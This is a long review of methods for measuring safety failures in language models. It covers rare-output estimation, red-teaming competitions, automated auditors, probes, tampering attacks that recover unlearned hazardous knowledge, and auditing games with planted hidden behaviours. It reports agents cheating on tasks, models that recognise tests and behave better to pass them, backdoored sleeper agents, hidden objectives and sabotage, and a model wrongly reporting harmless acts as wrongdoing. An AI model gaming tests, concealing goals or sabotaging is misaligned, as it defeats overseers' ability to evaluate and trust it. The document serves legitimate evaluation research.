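$$P_{x\sim p}(\text{output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output}]\right]$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the input under the original distribution, and the last factor is 1 if the rare output appears and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an output occurs once in a billion inputs, and *q* makes every input that causes it a million times more likely. Then the output should appear about 66 times in 65,536 runs. Weighting each appearance by a millionth and dividing the total by the number of runs gives the original rate of one in a billion.

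Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton's alternative doesn't need such inputs. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each activation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

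The comparison somewhat favored importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that it often estimates the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, which is common enough to measure. Their method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, generates variations on them, and repeats.

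In the one-layer and four-layer models, the staged method was less biased than recombining activations, and the two nearly tied in the two-layer model. When the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, recombining could perform better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer overestimates.

All these experiments concern a single token in a very small model. A harmful answer can be hundreds of tokens long and worded in countless ways. Wu and Hilton suggest asking another model whether each output is harmful and estimating how often it would answer "yes", but these experiments don't show that the estimates would be accurate at that scale.

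### Red-teaming and automated auditors

Testing a model on a fixed set of requests measures how often it fails on known kinds of request. Red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the model misbehave, can uncover kinds of failure that nobody has listed. A single confirmed case shows that a failure exists, but a developer needs a random sample of ordinary users' requests to estimate how often they would encounter it. Neither method can rule out failures on requests unlike those the testers tried.

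Human red-teamers bring ingenuity and knowledge of real situations, but they are expensive and uneven. The crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study produced 38,961 conversations. Public competitions are now much larger. The security company Gray Swan runs them and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. In the November round, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

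Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, though the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded. Many people may have sent only a few, but success probably also depends heavily on who is attacking. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what the most skilled attackers can do.

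Automated red-teaming uses a language model to write the attacks. It can produce 100,000 requests cheaply, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but requests written from one instruction may share the same few ideas. Jones and colleagues also note that an automated search can find failures too rare to occur in use and miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input. Their forecasts can help testers decide how to spend a budget. The forecasts were right about whether to use many requests from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one 63% of the time, or 79% when the true difference was more than a hundredfold. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

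AI auditors extend testing to long conversations and to agents. Petri, which Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025, gives an auditor model a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor writes the instructions for the model under test, plays the user, makes up the results of any tool calls, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the conversation for problems such as deception or help with misuse. In the first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 of these descriptions on 14 models. Some of the models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company releasing clean water into the sea. Testing with a list of harmful requests would not have revealed this behavior.

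An auditor can explore many more situations than a human team, but people still choose the starting descriptions. The judge can make the same errors as other graders, and the auditor and the model under test may have similar blind spots if they come from the same developer.

### Results for models released in 2026

Developers publish test results in system cards. Anthropic's cards include a harmless response rate, the share of clearly prohibited requests that a model handles safely. In August 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 97.84% for that model, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. The share of harmful responses was therefore about 2.2%, up from about 0.8% for Opus 4.6. The 2026 test also included a new category on illegal drugs,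 which complicates comparisons with the 2025 figures.

Later cards describe trade-offs between kinds of failure. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, refused malicious requests to its coding tool much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. It was also slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to harmful openings placed in its response, the weakness associated with shallow alignment. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly at a high rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but its responses in multi-turn conversations tended to be longer and more detailed than the company wanted.

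Rates of harmful outputs may not be comparable between models, because developers change what they count as harmful. For example, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked it from looking for security flaws in source code, but the otherwise matching safeguards on Claude Opus 5 allow this. A product can also contain more than one model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Testing the whole product is the right way to measure what users can get from it, but it can't show how much of the safety comes from RLHF or other training of the main model.

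Gray Swan's tracker provides an independent comparison of models across 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Two of the benchmarks measure how often jailbreak attempts get help with chemical or biological weapons, and another measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
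|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards. The real chance could be higher because attackers learn from their failures.

Press coverage concentrated on the cheating results, which do not measure harmful text. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of the 25 scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate suggests that a model respects the limits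 of its task, but the same model could still answer a disguised request for dangerous instructions. In the table, Gemini 4 Neon cheats ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its biological safeguards break only about twice as often.

Government testers have also concentrated on cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to check agents' reasoning and actions in cybersecurity tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Because this monitor may miss some cheating, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. All five leading models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for checking that conduct. In older agent tests, NIST had people confirm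 each case of cheating it reported, which guards against false alarms but not missed cases.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it does in use. A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently. Suppose a model fails on 1% of harmful requests in real use, but recognises 80% of test requests as tests and never fails on those. If it still fails on 1% of the rest, its measured failure rate will be 0.2%. Adding more requests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

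Models could recognise many tests by 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test above a random real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of one set of Anthropic's automated audits. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures may not hold for current ones. Counting stated suspicions also misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

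A model may notice a test and still behave as usual, so noticing alone doesn't distort the result. It matters most for a model that has learned to please its grader, as later snapshots of o3 seemed to have done in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. An artificial scenario can also make a model behave worse. This may have happened in the blackmail tests, if Kutasov and colleagues are right that the model treated the scenario as a dramatic story. A developer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that a model always looks safer when it knows it is being tested.

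Wu and Hilton consider the related problem of a model that checks whether it is still in training and behaves well only if it is. They suggest defining a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives at least a small probability to anything the model might encounter in use. A reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe over that distribution would cover the inputs that the model treats as real use. But the estimates would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities, and current methods achieve this only for single tokens in tiny models.

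A more practical remedy is to copy test requests from real conversations. These requests contain fewer signs of a test, unless the tester adds invented tools or an implausible setting. Jones and colleagues also suggest applying their forecasts to a model already in use, by tracking the highest elicitation probabilities among the requests people send. This removes the difference between test and use, but it can give a warning only after release, when some users may already have received harmful answers.

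## Testing the model's internals for the failures that remain

Testing a model's outputs can reveal only the failures that the test prompts trigger. Researchers with access to the model's activations and weights can also look for flaws that no tester thought to trigger and for abilities that training has hidden but not removed. They can do this with any open-weight model, but usually only the developer can do it with a closed one. The table lists four kinds of test.

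| Test | What researchers start with | What they measure | What counts as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Harmful requests that the model answers | Whether the activations mark the request as harmful | The model recognises the harm but answers, or doesn't recognise it |
| Comparison | The model before and after training | Which neurons or directions changed, and what they do | A change that has nothing to do with the purpose of the training |
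| Tampering | A model with a suppressed ability | How much of the ability returns after a change to the weights or activations | A small change restores most of it |
| Audit | A model with a planted flaw | How often investigators find the flaw, with and without internal access | Investigators miss it |

### Probes for requests that the model answers

When a model answers a harmful request, a probe can help show whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and still didn't refuse. If the probe finds a clear signal of harm in the activations, the model detected the harm but didn't connect it to a refusal. If it doesn't, the refusal mechanism had no clear signal to respond to. Ifebi and colleagues found both failures with harmful requests translated into other languages.

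If the problem is routing, a developer can use the probe to block the request instead of retraining the model. This takes little extra compute because the model already computes the activations that the probe reads. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* describes an early version that used the activations of safety neurons to predict whether a response would be harmful before the model wrote any of it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, probes now resist jailbreaks well enough for commercial use and need far less compute than a language model that classifies requests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems in which a probe screens the traffic and a classifier that needs more compute checks what the probe flags.

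Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and the probe flags 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. It will send 950 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones to the classifier, which then has to process only about 2% of the traffic. The classifier can't catch the other 50 harmful requests because it never receives them. A more sensitive setting might flag 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The probe would then miss only 10 harmful requests, but the classifier would have to process almost five times as many requests.

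Training a probe takes labelled examples, which a developer may not have for a new kind of harm. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's MLP neurons could detect harmful text without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most and the words they promote. In open-weight models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They seem most useful as a stopgap for harms that nobody has collected examples of.

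Probes can also detect problems that a model's outputs don't reveal. In 2024, Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when a backdoored "sleeper agent" model was about to misbehave, even though it had seemed safe during training. But researchers had planted those backdoors, and a flaw that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

False negatives are most likely on unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to generalise better to such inputs, but they mostly did not. A probe may also fail on the same requests as the model's own refusal mechanism if both rely on the same signal. The detection signal was much weaker in Frank's coded requests, so a monitor using that signal would probably have missed many of them too.

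### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who has just trained a model can narrow the search by comparing it with the version from before the training, because anything the training added must show up as a difference in the weights.

Shone and Dunlap used this approach in a blind audit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the audit in detail. They collected 68 LoRA adapters (sets of small add-on matrices). Of these, 58 gave a model a hidden behaviour, such as believing a false fact or assuming the user's gender, and ten were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and examined each model three times without knowing what it had been trained for.

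With access to outputs alone, the auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of its attempts. When it could also push the model further along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, it succeeded in 61%. Adding a readout of the neurons raised this to 75%. One model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with the neuron readout identified it in all three attempts.

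These rates cover only models that had something to find, so they don't include false alarms on clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 was both the auditor and the judge of whether each answer was right, so the two may share some mistakes. This is less of a concern because the judge had a description of the training to check answers against.

The method may not work as well on a chat model's full safety training as on an adapter trained for one narrow purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Minder and colleagues, which found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, sometimes so clearly that simple tools reveal what the training data were about. In the toxicity experiments, by contrast, DPO shifted nearly every neuron slightly. An auditor would find it much harder to pick out one unintended change among hundreds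 of thousands of intended or incidental ones. Comparing two versions of a model also can't reveal a problem they share, such as dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

### How near the surface a suppressed ability lies

Testers can't rank prompts by difficulty. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the model itself as a harsher test. If a harmful ability stays suppressed when testers alter the weights or activations, it should also stay suppressed when users can only write prompts.

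They tested this on unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and measured accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing would score 0.25, and the original model scored 0.70.

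| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting appeared nearly perfect when tested with prompts, but tampering recovered about nine tenths of what it had suppressed. The only method that resisted tampering well was designed to do so, and it badly impaired the model's ability to write fluently. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples undid every method that left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

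Some of this fine-tuning used biology papers, so the models might have learned a little from them. An earlier experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, which 凤凰网 also describes, controlled for this. They took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the tested facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

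A developer who will release a model only through a chat interface mainly needs to know whether tampering predicts what prompts can do. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also tried a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the defences' developers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of the worst that prompts can do, but the estimate is often much too high. For representation rerouting, for example, it would be 0.66, when the best prompt attack reached only 0.28. Because fine-tuning defeats nearly every method, it also does little to separate good methods from bad ones.

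Milder tampering was a better guide to which models were weaker. Deleting some of the weights, or fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, tended to recover more knowledge from models that were more vulnerable to prompts. When Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result from four attacks, the correlation with the true result was 0.77 if all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 if some were tampering, a modest gain. They also found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

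The evidence on refusal is more limited. Che and colleagues ran the same attacks on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Tampering defeated all the safety training, and fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a clear correlation between the success rates of the two kinds of attack. All the experiments also used one base model.

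*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks, defences and measurements, which should make it easier to repeat such tests on other models. It measures general ability as well as harmful compliance, so a model that complies after tampering but is no longer competent doesn't look more dangerous than it is. These tests are most needed for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can tamper with it, and the results therefore measure the risk directly.

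### What most unlearning leaves behind

Tampering can show that suppressed knowledge is recoverable, but it doesn'tEXPLAIN how training hid it. Shone and Dunlap studied that question in 23 public models that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. When the models answered 1,987 multiple-choice questions by picking a letter, some scored close to 25%, about what guessing would produce.

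The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Epifantsev and colleagues found the reverse, that asking for a letter brought out knowledge a model would otherwise refuse to share. A developer who tests in only one format can therefore be wrong in either direction. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, similarly reports that models which seemed to have forgotten something on standard tests appeared to remember more when researchers changed the questions and prompted them strategically.

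Neuron activity suggests that one group of methods hides knowledge by installing something like a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger. When the model reads such text, extra activity disrupts its computation. These methods looked the most successful on the ordinary test. For two of them, removing a single direction from the activations made the right answer rank first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%.

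With another group of unlearning methods, the model still computes the answer but suppresses it in the last layers. These methods amplify neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. In a few of the unlearned models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

A model with no knowledge of the subject can also rank a right answer first, either by luck or because the wording gives it away. Testing a model that had never learned any cybersecurity would show how much of the result these effects explain. The intervention results are harder to dismiss, because resetting a few neurons adds no facts. The other nine models may also still have the knowledge, hidden well enough to pass this test. Che and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning recovers knowledge from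 models that resist almost every other attempt to extract it.

Unlearning is a stricter test of the same problem because, unlike RLHF, unlearning methods were designed to remove knowledge. If they mostly hide it, there is even less reason to expect RLHF to erase it. Anthropic has also studied confining dangerous knowledge to separate modules during pretraining so that developers can switch those modules off.

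### Audits with a planted flaw

A tool that finds something in a real model is hard to evaluate, because nobody knows what it missed. Auditing games solve this by having one team train a model to have a hidden objective or habit. Other teams, who don't know what it is, then try to discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in the reward models used for RLHF. Three of the four teams found the objective, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Internal access seems to have helped, but the successful teams could also search the data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in another game that year, access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

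Human teams are scarce and can play each game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right.

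| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Needs internal access | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated Petri audits | No | 30.9% |
| Many raw text completions, with prompts from a second model | No | 58.0% |
| Many simulated user messages, with prompts from a second model | No | 53.2% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't need access to the model's internals. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the five internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the investigator slightly less successful. Steering towards honesty was the most harmful, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator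 to follow false leads.

Tools that revealed useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The same tool helped a lot in other cases. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it raised the success rate from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16, though one of the tools that needed no internal access reached 15 in 16.

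These results look much worse for internal tools than the 75% in Shone and Dunlap's audit, but several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Shone and Dunlap's auditor was a much stronger model, and it could compare each model with the version before fine-tuning, whereas the internal tools in *AuditBench* were mostly applied only to the finished model. Some of the hidden behaviours in Shone and Dunlap's audit also never appeared in the outputs, which puts an auditor without internal access at a particular disadvantage. Running the comparison method on the *AuditBench* models, with the same investigator for every tool, would show which difference matters most.

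Some audits may fail because the model has little hidden behaviour to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first screened 13 *AuditBench* models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. The paper's own method, which fine-tunes a limited set of parameters to bring out hidden behaviour, worked on all seven. It could still fail often on other models, since a method that works 65% of the time would succeed on all seven about once in 20 tries.

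In a newer method, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, investigators using this tool in one audit identified the cause of a planted fault in 12% of runs, without seeing the training data. Investigators who used conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did.

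Planted flaws may also differ from those that arise during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results in these games can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviour that wasn't planted. Even for planted flaws, success depends on how obvious the flaw is. When Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company, the audit caught an overt saboteur, but only when people read the transcripts. Automated investigators working alone missed subtler sabotage.

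### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers have begun to use these methods on models they are about to release. In the best-known case, from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this awareness. When they subtracted it during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

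Output tests alone could not have produced this estimate, and the method was simple. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, uses the case to argue that basic steering can be more useful than more complex methods. But subtracting a direction can also change a model in other ways, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show, so a result of this kind is convincing only if subtracting random directions of the same size doesn't have the same effect. The correction was also partial, so 8% may be too low.

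During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, internal tools also helped Anthropic's researchers explain why the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, descriptions of the model's activations showed that early on it represented the user as probably a native Russian speaker. This evidence led the researchers to guess that the training data contained English prompts paired with replies in other languages, and they later found such examples.

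Anthropic now reports measurements of test awareness taken from its new models' internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

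As cheema points out, the system card gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suppose that 2% of all transcripts contained misbehaviour, and that awareness completely prevented it in 43% of all transcripts. If the transcripts were otherwise alike, the rate without awareness would be 2% divided by 0.57, or about 3.5%, which is a fairly small correction. But a model may recognise the most dramatic scenarios most easily, and it would also be most likely to misbehave in those. The true correction could then be much larger, as it seems to have been for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating the audits with the awareness suppressed would give a direct estimate.

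So far, internal evidence is only one part of the case for releasing a model. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from its previous rating of very low. Anthropic attributes this change, which the *Risk Report* had already discussed, to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

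### How far to trust internal tests

Some researchers hope that interpretability will eventually provide much stronger guarantees. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that developers can find jailbreaks only by trial and error, but that looking inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. A related argument is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could imitate good behaviour perfectly, so developers could detect the deception only by examining the model's internals.

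Nanda once believed this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, through interpretability or any other method, but still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one of several imperfect safeguards. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda spoke of needing "a portfolio of different things" and singled out probes as a simple technique that works.

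No internal test described here is nearly reliable enough for a developer to rule out a catastrophic failure. Different methods can also identify different parts of the same network, as they did in the searches for the weights and attention heads behind refusal. An auditor who finds no suspicious component may therefore have used the wrong method. Findings also vary between models, so a tool that works on a model with 8 billion parameters needs to be tested again on a larger one.

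Critics have attacked the position from both sides. Someone replying to Nanda's post pointed out that developers may also need to convince others that a model is deceptive, and doubted that internal evidence could do this. Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of understanding networks completely, partly because having a real mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that judging interpretability by immediate results favours tools that improve a score without adding understanding. One example it gives is natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the description may be invented. *Scalable End to End Interpretability* proposes a middle way, which is to train specialised AI assistants to do the interpreting.

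Gao's argument is strongest for edge cases, where a developer must predict behaviour that no test has covered. Nanda's is stronger as advice for anyone releasing a model now, though using several safeguards helps most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose that a probe and an output classifier each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 requests will get past both. If the same disguises work against both, as many as 100 will. A weaker classifier that missed 200 requests, but only five of those the probe missed, would let only five through when paired with the probe. Developers can measure this overlap by running every safeguard on the same set of known failures.
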